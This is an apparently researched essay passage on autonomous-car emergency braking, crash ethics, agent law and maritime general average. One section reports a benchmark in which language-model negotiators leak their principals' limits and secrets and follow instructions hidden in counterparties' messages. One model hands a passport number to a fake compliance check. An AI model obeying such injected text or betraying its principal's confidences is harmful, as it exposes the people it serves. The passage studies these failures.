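Car 1 puts its own braking time in its warning. Car 3's braking time has to be settled in advance, so the cars agree on how long each will wait after car 1 starts braking. Radio messages sometimes fail, so car 1 repeats the warning every 100 milliseconds, and the wait has to be long enough for one to get through. If 3% of messages fail for each car along the line, car 3 misses about 6% of them. To reduce the chance of missing every warning to 1%, car 3 needs n attempts, where 0.06ⁿ = 0.01. This gives n = 1.64, or about 160 ms. The same kind of calculation gives about 140 ms for car 2. Car 1 can't send a fraction of a message, so in practice the wait must be long enough for two.

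At 20 m/s, car 3 covers 3.2 m in 160 ms, more than half the 6 m margin in the first example. But human drivers take far longer to react.

### When only one car gets the message

No wait is long enough to make agreement certain. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals on opposite hills who can win only by attacking together. The enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley between them. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but can't be sure the message arrived until the second confirms it. The second then can't be sure the confirmation arrived until the first acknowledges it, and so on.

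Sending more messages doesn't help. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of the last message can't know whether it will arrive, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never comes. The last message therefore wasn't needed, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. A joint attack is guaranteed only if the generals would attack without any message. For the cars, that would mean braking whether or not there was an emergency.

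More attempts do make a mismatch less likely, which is all that most engineering needs. But a protocol for emergencies has to specify what happens in the remaining cases. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, work through them. In what they call normal braking, cars 2 and 3 each brake as hard as they can as soon as the warning arrives. In coordinated braking, both wait until their agreed times and car 2 then brakes more gently. If both warnings come too late, the cars brake normally. There are two mismatches:

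- Car 3's warning is late. Car 2 brakes gently at the agreed time, believing that the plan is in force, and car 3 brakes when it finally hears.
- Car 2's warning is late. Car 3 waits for the agreed time, although it already knows about the emergency, and car 2 brakes as hard as it can when it finally hears.

These have very different results in the first example. Suppose car 2 brakes at 4.86 m/s² and car 3's warning makes it start braking 0.1 seconds late. Car 3 rolls 2 m further and still stops with a metre to spare. Now suppose car 3 hears after 0.1 seconds and waits until 0.8 seconds as agreed, but car 2 hears only after 0.6 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². Car 2 then stops 5.4 m too early for car 3 to avoid hitting it. Trying to coordinate causes this crash, because car 3 would have stopped with more than 8 m to spare if it had braked as soon as it heard.

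Sidorenko and colleagues therefore allow coordinated braking only if its risk is no higher than that of normal braking. Risk here means expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible case, including the mismatches, weighted by the probability of that case.

This is a sensible minimum, but it applies to the average over all cases and the total over all cars. Car 3's owner could face a higher risk than under normal braking, as long as the other two gained more than that owner lost. In bargaining terms, normal braking is the disagreement outcome, and an owner who expects to do worse than that has no reason to join. Applying the test to each car separately would rule out some plans with lower total harm, but would make three competing companies much more likely to sign.

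Letting one car choose at least avoids another kind of failure. Wartnaby and Bellan (2019), in *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control*, tested a scheme with no leader and no explicit agreement. Each car broadcast its planned path and the path it would prefer if the others made way, and each tried mildly to keep clear of the others' preferred paths. In one simulation, five cars got past an obstacle this way without colliding.

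But when two cars in the outer lanes of a road approached separate obstacles at the same speed, both steered for the gap between them. Each then detected the other's plan and braked, which seemed to free the gap, so both steered for it again, and they kept alternating. A 5 m head start for one car solved the problem, but slight differences did not always do so. The researchers suggest breaking the tie by adding random noise and some memory of the previous plan. In the three-car scheme, position in the line determines which car decides.

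### How much coordination helps

The 2024 study compares normal and coordinated braking in three simulated situations where messages sometimes fail:

- In the first, normal braking avoids any accident a little over 80% of the time. Coordinated braking avoids one every time, provided car 2 brakes at between 3.9 and 6.8 m/s².
- In the second, the cars wait for only one warning. The chance of no accident rises from about 15% to 94%, and the risk falls from 2.66 to 0.18.
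- In the third, normal braking has a 1.8% chance of avoiding an accident and coordinated braking has none. But coordinated braking keeps the total harm to 2 m/s or less in 88.7% of cases, compared with 1.8% for normal braking.

The third result is awkward for a rule that puts avoiding accidents above everything else, because that rule would choose normal braking. Hardly anyone would give up an 89% chance of a mild bump for a 1.8% chance of no crash and a worse crash otherwise.

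The benefit on a real road would probably be smaller. In these simulations, a car that misses the radio warning does nothing, but a real car 2's radar would also detect car 1 slowing down, so normal braking would do better than it does here. The comparison is most convincing for the information radar can't provide, which is car 3's braking ability.

### A learned braking plan

Car 2 could brake gently at first, to give car 3 time to slow down, and then brake harder. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) used reinforcement learning to find such plans. In this method, a program improves by trial and error according to a score. Their score penalised severe collisions, close approaches and jerky braking, and gave a bonus for a run without a collision.

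It is hard to tell when a learned plan will go wrong, so the researchers added a check. When an emergency begins, car 2 first uses the 2023 equations to find the constant braking rate that does the least total harm. It then simulates the learned plan and adds up the harm from any collisions. Car 2 follows the learned plan only if its predicted harm is no higher than that of constant braking. Otherwise, it brakes at the constant rate.

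The tests covered 10,000 random situations, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s, and used two learning methods, SAC and PPO. Harm here is based on the squared closing speed, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Car 2's braking | Situations with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
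| Learned with SAC, plus the check | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Learned with PPO, plus the check | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Most of the reduction in harm comes from the simple equations. The learned plans reduce harm further, mainly by avoiding more collisions altogether. There can't be many more collisions left to avoid, because by the same arithmetic as for the gaps of 5 m and 7 m, car 2 had too little road to prevent a collision in a little more than half of these situations, however it braked.

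The check matters most when the program is poorly trained. Wang and colleagues deliberately tested a program that had not finished training in another 5,000 situations. Without the check, it collided less often than constant braking (74.7% against 85.3%), but its average harm was higher (12.2 against 9.9) because some of its crashes were severe. With the check, its collision rate fell to 59.9% and its average harm to 7.4.

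The check depends on the accuracy of car 2's predictions, though. If car 3's brakes are worse than its messages indicate, both predictions will be wrong in the same way and comparing them won't reveal the error. The study also assumes that car 2 has all the information it needs before it starts braking, so it doesn't test what happens when messages fail.

The check also covers only total harm, so it places no limit on who bears it. In one situation, with 5 m in front of car 2 and 9 m behind, the PPO plan first accelerated towards car 1 and then braked as hard as possible, which kept more distance from car 3. The SAC plan braked most of the way and kept more distance from car 1, although both methods were trained on the same score. Car 1's owner would want to know which method car 2's maker had used, but neither that owner nor car 3's would have had any say in the choice.

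### The argument for least total harm

These studies leave the choice of weights to others. If every weight is one, the argument for minimising the total goes roughly like this:

1. Some cars will collide whatever car 2 does, and its braking determines which ones and how hard.
2. One scale can measure the harm to people in different cars.
3. A given amount of harm is equally bad whoever suffers it, so a smaller total is better.
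4. No owner has a right that rules out the plan with the smallest total.
5. Car 2 should therefore follow that plan.

The physics in the first step is sound when the gaps are short enough. The other steps are all open to dispute.

The formula attaches weights to cars rather than people, so with equal weights an empty taxi counts for as much as a minibus with eight passengers. Weighting each car by its number of occupants would fix that, but it would also invite arguments about whether children should count for more. Companies would also want high weights for their own cars, partly because many buyers prefer a car that protects its occupants first. If the makers choose the weights, the sum is therefore hardly a shared standard of fairness. A regulator could instead set the weights and make them the same for everyone. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a step in that direction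 in 2017, when it rejected any distinction by personal features such as age or sex.

Heavier cars create a different problem. In a collision between a 3,000 kg car and a 1,000 kg car, the people in the light car suffer three quarters of the harm, and minimising the total doesn't correct this. The case resembles that of the armoured lorry, whose owner got better terms by having less to lose. The laws of motion cause the imbalance in any given crash, whatever the rule, but car 2 is choosing between crashes. It could take account of who is least likely to survive them by giving harm to people in light cars a larger weight in the total. The owners of heavy cars might then object that car 2 was steering harm towards them because they had bought something sturdy.

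#### Consent

Car 2 is part of every collision, and its software controls how severe the collision is. If all three cars have the same mass, car 2 takes exactly half of the total harm, so the plan with the smallest total is also the best one for its occupants. They have reason to object only when the masses or the weights differ.

In an invented example, cars 1 and 2 weigh 1,000 kg each and car 3 weighs 3,000 kg. Car 2 can hit car 1 at a closing speed of 5 m/s or let car 3 hit it at 4.5 m/s. Letting car 3 hit it causes less total harm, but raises the harm to car 2 from 2.5 to about 3.4. The passenger in car 2 is hurt more so that others are hurt less, and may never have agreed to that.

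The best reply is that people could agree to the policy in advance. A car is sometimes first in the line, sometimes in the middle and sometimes last. Over many trips, a rule that reduces total harm reduces the expected harm to nearly everyone, so a careful buyer would choose it. This argument is weaker for people who always drive the lightest car on the road. It is also weaker for car 1's owner in the second example, who would have escaped if everyone had braked normally and who may face only one such emergency in a lifetime.

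Most of this objection would disappear if the cars chose the smallest total only from plans that leave no car worse off than under normal braking. In the second example, this limit raises the total by 0.18 m/s. The increase could be much larger in other cases, for instance if the limit ruled out a slight knock to car 1 that would save the passengers in car 3 from serious injury. Most people would probably want car 2 to give car 1 that knock, and car 1's owner could then reasonably expect compensation.

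#### Equal chances

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that losses to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the sum. If he could save either one person or five others, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. If he is right, the cars shouldn't choose a plan by totaling the harm to everyone. When one plan harms the people in car 1 and another harms those in car 3, each of them might deserve an equal chance of escaping.

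A lottery adds little expected harm when the plans are about equally good. In the second example, a coin toss between hitting car 1 at 4.53 m/s and letting car 3 hit car 2 at 4.71 m/s raises the expected total by only 0.09 over always hitting car 1. The calculation is far too imprecise to justify always choosing the same victim on the basis of so small a difference. But if one plan meant a dented bumper and the other a broken neck, tossing a coin would be perverse. Taurek's argument about numbers doesn't clearly require it, since he was comparing losses of the same size.

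John Broome's account of fairness is easier to apply. Broome holds that people's claims to a good should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a lottery partly makes up for this by giving each claimant a chance of it. But a large enough difference in total harm can outweigh fairness. On this view, car 2 would draw lots in near-ties, which someone would still have to define, and otherwise choose the crash with the smaller total harm.

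#### The worst-off

Derek Leben proposed in 2017 that a car should estimate each person's chance of survival under each available action, then choose the action that gives the worst-off person the highest chance. He based this on John Rawls's idea that rules are fair if people would accept them without knowing which position they would occupy.

Leben's rule, with harm standing in for the chance of survival, can choose a crash that does more total harm. Suppose car 1 weighs 1,000 kg and the other two weigh 3,000 kg each. If car 2 hits car 1 at 4 m/s, the harm is 3 to car 1 and 1 to car 2. If car 3 hits car 2 at 4.5 m/s, the harm is 2.25 to each. The first crash does less total harm (4 rather than 4.5), but the worst harm to any one car is lower in the second (2.25 rather than 3), so the rule would choose the second. This is an attractive answer to the complaint about heavy cars, because it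 protects the people in the lightest car and adds only 0.5 to the total harm.

Taken strictly, however, the rule would accept any amount of extra harm to everyone else to make the worst-off person even slightly better off. A defender can say that such choices are rare in a line of three cars. A designer could cap the extra total harm, but that would mean adding up harm across people, which the rule was meant to avoid.

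For cars with different owners, minimising total harm within the limit set by normal braking looks like the best starting point. It is easy to compute and gives every owner a reason to take part, and a lottery could settle near-ties. This approach does little for light cars, which fare badly under normal braking and would still do so.

### Standards and radios in 2026

Carmakers would need a common language for any of this. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) is the groundwork for a European one (ETSI is a European body that sets telecommunications standards). It describes four levels of cooperation, which it takes from the American engineering society SAE:

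- Status-sharing: a vehicle broadcasts where it is and how fast it is going.
- Intent-sharing: it also broadcasts what it plans to do.
- Agreement-seeking: vehicles propose a joint manoeuvre and accept or refuse it.
- Prescriptive: a vehicle or roadside station with special permission, such as a police car, tells others what to do.

The three-car scheme falls between sharing intentions and seeking agreement, because the cars settle their waiting times beforehand but car 2 can brake without the others' agreement. Under agreement-seeking, a car can make a request or an offer. The others can answer explicitly or change the path they broadcast, which counts as a yes. They can also make counter-proposals, which can take several rounds when more vehicles are involved. A lane change leaves time for that, but a wait of 160 ms does not. ETSI's examples include lane changes, merging, crossings, toll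 barriers and wrong-way drivers, but not dividing the harm of an unavoidable crash.

In the United States, SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, defines messages and procedures for vehicles to share and coordinate manoeuvres. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (January 2026) still described the European standard as "ongoing".

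Few cars could use these messages anyway. Volkswagen has fitted V2V radios to the Golf in Europe since the eighth generation launched in late 2019, but most cars on the road in 2026 have none. American regulators proposed requiring them in new cars in 2016 and dropped the proposal in 2023. Even the three robotaxi fleets that blocked each other in Austin had no way to communicate.

A car without a radio is hard for the others to plan around. In *LAST-V2X*, a system for testing V2X software, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a receiver can notice late messages and switch to a safe fallback, but a vehicle that never transmits gives no such sign. If car 3 has no radio, car 2 has to guess car 3's mass and brakes from its own rear sensors.

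Safety rules also limit what a car may do in response to a radio message. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) write that today's standard V2X messages don't meet the safety requirements for triggering full emergency braking, because braking at full force on a false alarm would be dangerous. The engineers, who work for the car-parts maker Bosch, therefore let radio messages trigger only partial braking at 4 m/s² and leave full braking at 9 m/s² to the car's own sensors.

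Even this limited use of radio helps a great deal. In a simulation of 925 real German junction crashes, sensors alone prevented 34% to 39%, depending on the equipment. Partial braking triggered by radio prevented up to 74%, and the two together prevented up to 88%. The simulation assumed that every vehicle had a radio and every message arrived.

But 4 m/s² isn't enough for the three-car scheme. With gaps of 12 and 10 m, car 2 must brake at 4.46 m/s² or more to avoid car 1, so its own sensors would have to confirm the danger first. With gaps of 5 and 7 m, car 2 would hit car 1 if held to 4 m/s², and car 3 would avoid a collision. Which owner bore the loss would then depend on a limit that engineers chose to prevent false alarms.

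## Cars and assistants that put their own principal first

A car that minimises total harm may hurt its own passenger to spare people in other cars, as the middle car in the line of three might. Its owner could fairly object that people buy or hire an agent to look after them. But an agent that always puts its principal first will shift losses onto anyone whose agent yields more readily, or who has no agent.

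### What car buyers wanted

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,928 Americans online in six studies, and the journal *Science* published the work in 2016. Most of their questions described a driverless car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. People approved of such a car but did not want to own it:

- Of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second group, only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.
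- A third group imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. Their median likelihood of buying a car that would protect them was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a car that would minimise deaths.
- A fourth group shared out 100 points among different programs. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars and 33 as one to buy.
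- The last group gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying a car if the government left the program alone, and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths.

The researchers call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if other people's cars minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that doesn't. They also warned that these opinions came at the very start of a public debate and might change. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and people don't normally choose a car by imagining their own child's death.

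Later surveys found more varied preferences. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) put similar choices to 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Most British respondents wanted a car that would save the most lives or save their family, while the Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory setting than one that let them choose. The paper also reviews a survey of 580 people in China, who had no clear preference between saving the most lives and saving the occupants, but would pay more for a car that saved the occupants.

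People's answers also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues found this in seven studies (*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, 2019), and Takaguchi and colleagues cite other studies in which people who took the pedestrian's point of view were more willing to endanger the car's occupants. This matters when both parties own cars, because another buyer's car might sacrifice any one of them.

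People seem more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed Germans a driverless car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right in 99 small steps. A collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle position made one least likely. The sample was representative at first, but only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study.

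On average, participants moved the car away from the neighbouring vehicle with more people and towards the one with fewer. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the car themselves, although leaving the middle made their own death more likely. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may be milder when people face risks.

That generosity added little to the passenger's own risk, however, and most of the burden fell on the person in the emptier car. Near the safest position, a small shift hardly changes the total risk, but it moves a good deal of risk from one neighbour to the other. If the risk of hitting a neighbour grows exponentially as the gap shrinks, a shift that cuts the risk to the fuller car by 26% raises the risk to the emptier one by 35% and the passenger's own risk by less than 5%.

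### The argument for one mandatory setting

The ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that owners should not choose how their cars behave in such crashes. Their opponents Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, give a fair summary of the position. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. An owner is safer in a self-protective car, whatever other owners choose.
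2. Owners who have a choice will therefore choose self-protection.
3. If every car protects its own occupants, more people die than if every car minimises deaths.
4. Since anyone might end up in either car, everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths.
5. Only a mandatory setting can achieve this.

In their example, three people travel in two cars, each is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, and the people in only one car can survive. If both cars minimise deaths, the lone traveller dies. If both protect their own occupants, chance decides which car is lost, and an average of 1.5 people die. Each person's risk is therefore a third in the first case and a half in the second. The same assumptions also give the risk to someone who chooses differently from everyone else:

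| Your car's setting | Your risk if the others minimise deaths | Your risk if the others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect you | 1/6 | 1/2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because self-protection lowers your risk whatever others choose, but if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is a half instead of the third it would be if nobody did.

The table depends on the assumption that chance spares one car when neither gives way. On the mountain road, both would crash, so the game is Chicken and self-protection is no longer always the best choice. Owners need a common rule even more in Chicken, because if neither car gives way, they lose everything that either could have saved.

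It is less certain that all owners would choose self-protection. The American surveys suggest that many would, but the Japanese answers suggest that many would not. Carmakers may decide the matter before buyers do. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that it is wrong for any firm to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done it, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to follow, because buyers would switch to those cars anyway and one firm's restraint would achieve nothing. This duty is fragile, because a firm that expects a rival to break it soon has a strong commercial reason to break it first. Berkey himself doubts that many firms would comply, and would prefer a law.

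More people would clearly die if every car protected its own occupants first. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus with 31 people aboard swerves into the path of a driverless car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus will then have a 90% chance of going over the edge. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car stays in its lane and less than 0.5 if it hits the wall.

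The premise that everyone would be safer is the weakest. It holds for people who are as likely to be in a fuller car as in an emptier one. In the three-person example, someone who always commutes alone would die every time under the mandatory setting, but only half the time if both cars protected their own occupants. They might still accept the rule because they think it is fair or because their children ride in fuller cars, but not for their own safety. Berkey notes a similar exception for people who always drive a dangerous road in the same direction.

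On the other hand, people who can't afford a driverless car would clearly benefit from the rule. Berkey expects the first owners to be fairly rich, so cars that favoured their occupants would shift risk from richer people to poorer ones.

A mandate could also backfire by putting people off driverless cars. Suppose these cars prevented 90% of road deaths, matching an optimistic estimate that Bonnefon and colleagues cite for accidents. If the mandate kept 1% of traffic with human drivers, the deaths not prevented would equal nearly 1% of today's total. Crashes in which the car can choose the victim probably account for a smaller share of deaths, so even a small fall in sales could cause more deaths than the mandate prevented. The survey answers of 21 and 59 are not sales figures, though, and buyers might stop caring about the setting if they learned how rarely it mattered. Berkey thinks firms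 should tell them this before giving in to their preferences.

### The argument for letting owners choose

Contissa and colleagues would give the passenger a knob with three settings: altruistic, which puts other people first; impartial; and egoistic, which puts the occupants first. Their reason is mainly legal. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a grave danger they did not cause. A driver who saves himself at a pedestrian's expense might use this defence. A programmer who made the same choice months earlier, while in no danger, probably couldn't use it if the program killed several people to save one. The knob gives the choice back to the passenger, whose life is at stake. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and an insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

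A finer version of the knob takes the probability of death into account. The passenger gives their own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and another person's life gets 1 − *x*. For each option, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by that person's probability of death, then picks the option with the lower score. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28, so the car would go straight.

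The setting *x* determines how much risk the car will impose on a stranger to protect its passenger. At 0.6, the car will impose up to 1.5 times as much risk as it spares its passenger. At 0.95, the ratio is 19 to 1, and the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 10% risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. A limit would be easy to write down, since a maximum ratio of 2 to 1, for instance, means that *x* can't exceed two thirds.

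The knob accommodates people's moral disagreements, and the British and Japanese answers suggest that it would sell cars. But the defence of necessity fits a terrified driver better than someone who chose a setting long before the emergency. Even according to the proposal, choosing in advance removes the excuse that the driver merely let the car carry on, and a court might reject the necessity defence for the same reason.

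A more serious problem is that the proposal covers one car with a knob and people outside it without one. On the mountain road, neither the egoistic nor the altruistic setting works if both cars use it. If one is egoistic and the other altruistic, nobody crashes, but the altruist makes the sacrifice every time. A higher insurance premium would make the egoist pay something, though not to the altruist, and a rich owner could easily afford it. Berkey objects that relative safety on the road should not be for sale in this way.

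### German law and the Ethical Valence Theory

Germany has taken part of this choice away from owners and carmakers. Its ethics commission published a code in 2017, and in July 2021 parliament passed an act on cars that drive themselves within approved areas. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) compares the two. The act gives human life priority over property, and when a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The code rejects offsetting one person's life against another's. According to Takaguchi and colleagues, it also opposes sacrificing pedestrians to save a car's occupants.

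These rules would settle some versions of the mountain road case. If the taxi had a passenger who might be hurt in the ditch and the van had nobody aboard, the van would have to take the ditch, however valuable its cargo. If nobody was in either vehicle, the priority of life over property would not determine which should yield. If each had a passenger, the agents would know to ignore facts such as the passengers' ages, but they would not know which vehicle should yield.

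Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act leaves open whether a car may consider how many people it would hit, or treat a jaywalker differently from someone obeying the law. They think the act probably rules out sacrificing some people to save others, as the commission and the constitutional court do. If so, Germany could still mandate a setting, but perhaps not the one Gogoll and Müller propose, which sacrifices the smaller group.

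Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, look for a middle way between a fully impartial car and one that always puts its passengers first. In their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the road has a claim on the car not to hurt them, and the claim is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a valence, an extra weight based on criteria the designers choose, which can include being the car's passenger. The car acts on the strongest claim and does not add up claims across people, so many slight injuries can't outweigh one terrible injury.

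Suppose swerving would break the passenger's wrist and going straight would break a cyclist's back. The cyclist's claim is much stronger, so a car with a modest preference for its passenger would still swerve. If both faced a broken wrist, the car would protect the passenger. This seems close to what most people accept from a human driver, who may favor their family, but only within limits. The theory leaves the size of the preference to designers and society, although the German ban on using personal features would exclude many possible criteria.

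Even a small preference for a car's own passenger fails as a tie-break when both cars apply it. If their passengers face equal injuries, each car will rank its own passenger's claim higher.

### What an agent owes in law

Human agents also have to balance a client's interests against everyone else's, and courts have had centuries to work out their duties. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes five of them from a standard American summary of agency law and turns each into a check on software that negotiates for someone:

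- Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit. The software fails if it accepts terms worse than the principal's limit.
- Obedience means staying within the authority the principal gave. The software fails if it accepts an offer, or shares a protected document, that needed approval first.
- Confidentiality means keeping the principal's secrets. The software fails if it reveals a sensitive fact, a weakness such as a deadline, or the principal's limit.
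- Candour means honest dealing. The check is whether the software asks the principal to approve an amount that the other side hasn't offered.
- Diligence means making a proper effort. The check is whether the software takes a complaint higher when a company stonewalls.

An agent's duties to its principal don't let it harm outsiders freely. In American law, the duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and an agent who wrongfully injures someone is liable even if the principal ordered it. An estate agent who hides a flooded cellar from a buyer can't use loyalty to the seller as a defense. Software can't pay damages, so the people and firms behind it have to build these limits into it.

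The law forbids wrongful harm but allows hard bargaining. A negotiator may usually keep quiet about how badly the client needs a deal, even if the other side accepts a worse one as a result. In a shared emergency, the same silence might put the wrong vehicle in the ditch.

### How faithful the models were

In Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a language model negotiates a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle for a simulated principal, in at most ten turns. Each of the 252 situations has seven versions of the other side, one cooperative and six that use tactics such as false urgency or a low opening offer. The other side follows a fixed script, so every model faces the same opponent. A model succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

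The 17 models succeeded in 6% to 75% of the 1,435 test scenarios, while a simple program with hand-written rules succeeded in 92%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. All but one of the models revealed their principal's limit to the other side more often than they violated it. The models followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the cases that contained them. One model gave out a passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check.

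The scripted opponent was designed to offer exactly the other side's limit once that limit was disclosed. The hand-written program normally won 70% of the available gain, but it won nothing when a sentence stating its limit was added. Real opponents often exploit disclosure less fully. Liu tested only models with downloadable weights and at most 120 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off or kept short, so the scores are a poor guide to the best assistants of late 2026.

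The score also does not measure what happens to the other party, which is a larger gap for shared emergencies. Liu wrote a test for false claims made to the other party but did not use it in the reported results. A model could therefore get a refund by lying and still receive full marks. On the mountain road, such a model could exaggerate its own repair costs.

The duty of confidentiality makes it harder for two agents to find the least harmful manoeuvre. They need to know what going into each ditch would cost, and a good negotiator hides that kind of figure. In the benchmark, a model that is unsure of its authority can use a turn to ask its principal, but the van's agent can't ask anyone. If the van's owner wants it to disclose repair costs, or to accept a loss of up to $10,000, the owner has to authorise that before the van leaves the depot.

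The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models to treat instructions from people who aren't their principals as information rather than orders, while still showing those people decency and care. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives no authority by default to instructions in web pages, files and other outside material, and it forbids helping a user to cause serious harm. An assistant that followed either document would ignore the fake compliance check. Neither document has a formula for dividing an unavoidable loss between a user and a stranger, so an assistant would have to use its judgement, and the other party's assistant might judge differently.

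### When to be loyal

A company usually does better to look after its own interests when it chooses a protocol than when the rocks are already falling. Suppose the freight company can join a protocol that puts the cheaper vehicle in the ditch and splits the bill, which costs it $3,000 on the mountain road. Or it can stay out and tell its vans never to give way. That costs nothing if the other vehicle yields and $24,000 if it doesn't, so staying out saves money only if fewer than one in eight of the vehicles it meets also refuse to give way. For the taxi company, which would lose $48,000 in a crash, the figure is one in sixteen. If refusing saves money at first, other companies will copy it until so many vehicles refuse that it no longer does.

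Companies will still favour their own interests when they choose a rule in advance. A firm with heavy lorries, or a quarry whose trucks always travel downhill, knows roughly how a rule will affect it and will lobby for one that suits it. But it will have to do so in front of competitors, insurers and regulators, who will have months to check its figures, and someone can speak for the cyclist who has no agent. If the choice is left to the last two seconds, only other selfish agents can limit what a selfish agent does.

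An agent should keep some loyalty to its principal in a shared emergency. An airliner's collision computer follows the shared rule about direction, then picks the mildest manoeuvre that will work, which suits its own passengers. A car could likewise favour its occupants in any choice its protocol leaves open. Its owner could also refuse beforehand any protocol that doesn't cap the risk to the people inside. If the other agent breaks the rules, a loyal agent should still get its principal out of danger, even if that means driving into the ditch when it was the other vehicle's turn to do so, and leave the dispute over money for later.

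## Cargo thrown overboard: sharing the loss afterwards

An agent can more easily accept a loss for its principal if the other side will have to share it. Merchants at sea have relied on this arrangement since antiquity. When a crew throws cargo overboard to save a ship, everyone whose property survives helps pay for the lost cargo, in proportion to the value each had at risk. This is called general average, "average" being an old maritime word for damage or loss.

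The earliest statement of the rule for ships is in the *Digest*, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, which credits it to the island of Rhodes. Anderlini and Teitelbaum (2024), in *The Law of General Average*, quote its principle that "the sacrifice for the common good must be made good by common contribution." Mataix Ferrándiz, in *Lex Rhodia de iactu*, calls the Rhodian law itself enigmatic, but the Roman reasoning is clearer. According to Dostalík (2019), in *Lex Rhodia de iactu and General Average*, the Romans reasoned that nobody should get richer at another's expense, as the owners of the saved goods would if they paid nothing. The Babylonian Talmud has a version for land, in which travellers in a caravan share the cost of buying off robbers according to the value of each traveller's goods.

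The rule is still in use. The owner of the cargo ship Dali declared general average in April 2024, three weeks after the ship knocked down a bridge in Baltimore.

### When owners must contribute

Many shipping contracts adopt a standard set of terms, the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016*. Under these terms and the court decisions behind them, owners must contribute if four conditions hold:

- The ship and cargo are in danger together. A refrigerated container that breaks down endangers only its own contents, so its owner pays to save them.
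- Someone makes the sacrifice on purpose. Cargo that a wave sweeps off the deck doesn't count, and neither does cutting away a mast that the storm has already wrecked.
- The sacrifice is reasonable and out of the ordinary.
- It works. American courts list success as a separate requirement. The rules get much the same result by basing contributions on what the property is worth when the voyage ends, so if the ship sinks anyway, there is nothing left to contribute from.

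The rules cover only direct losses. If a ship shelters in port and its cargo of Christmas toys therefore arrives in January, nobody compensates the cargo's owner for the lost sales.

The loss is shared even when someone is at fault. If a careless captain runs the ship aground, the owners of the saved cargo must still help pay for the lost cargo. They can then sue the shipowner, or refuse the shipowner's own claims because of the captain's mistake. According to the trade magazine WorkBoat, a shipowner at fault generally can't benefit from general average, though courts allow exceptions. Two agents could also share the loss first and settle fault later, so that they would not have to work out who caused the danger before acting.

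A specialist called an average adjuster calculates who owes what. Owners have 12 months after the voyage to report the value of their property. If an owner misses that deadline, the adjuster can estimate the value, and the owner can overturn the estimate only by showing within two months that it is manifestly incorrect. The adjuster also holds any cash deposits in a separate account. The process can take years, but the captain only needs to know during the storm that someone will carry it out.

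### The cheapest sacrifice

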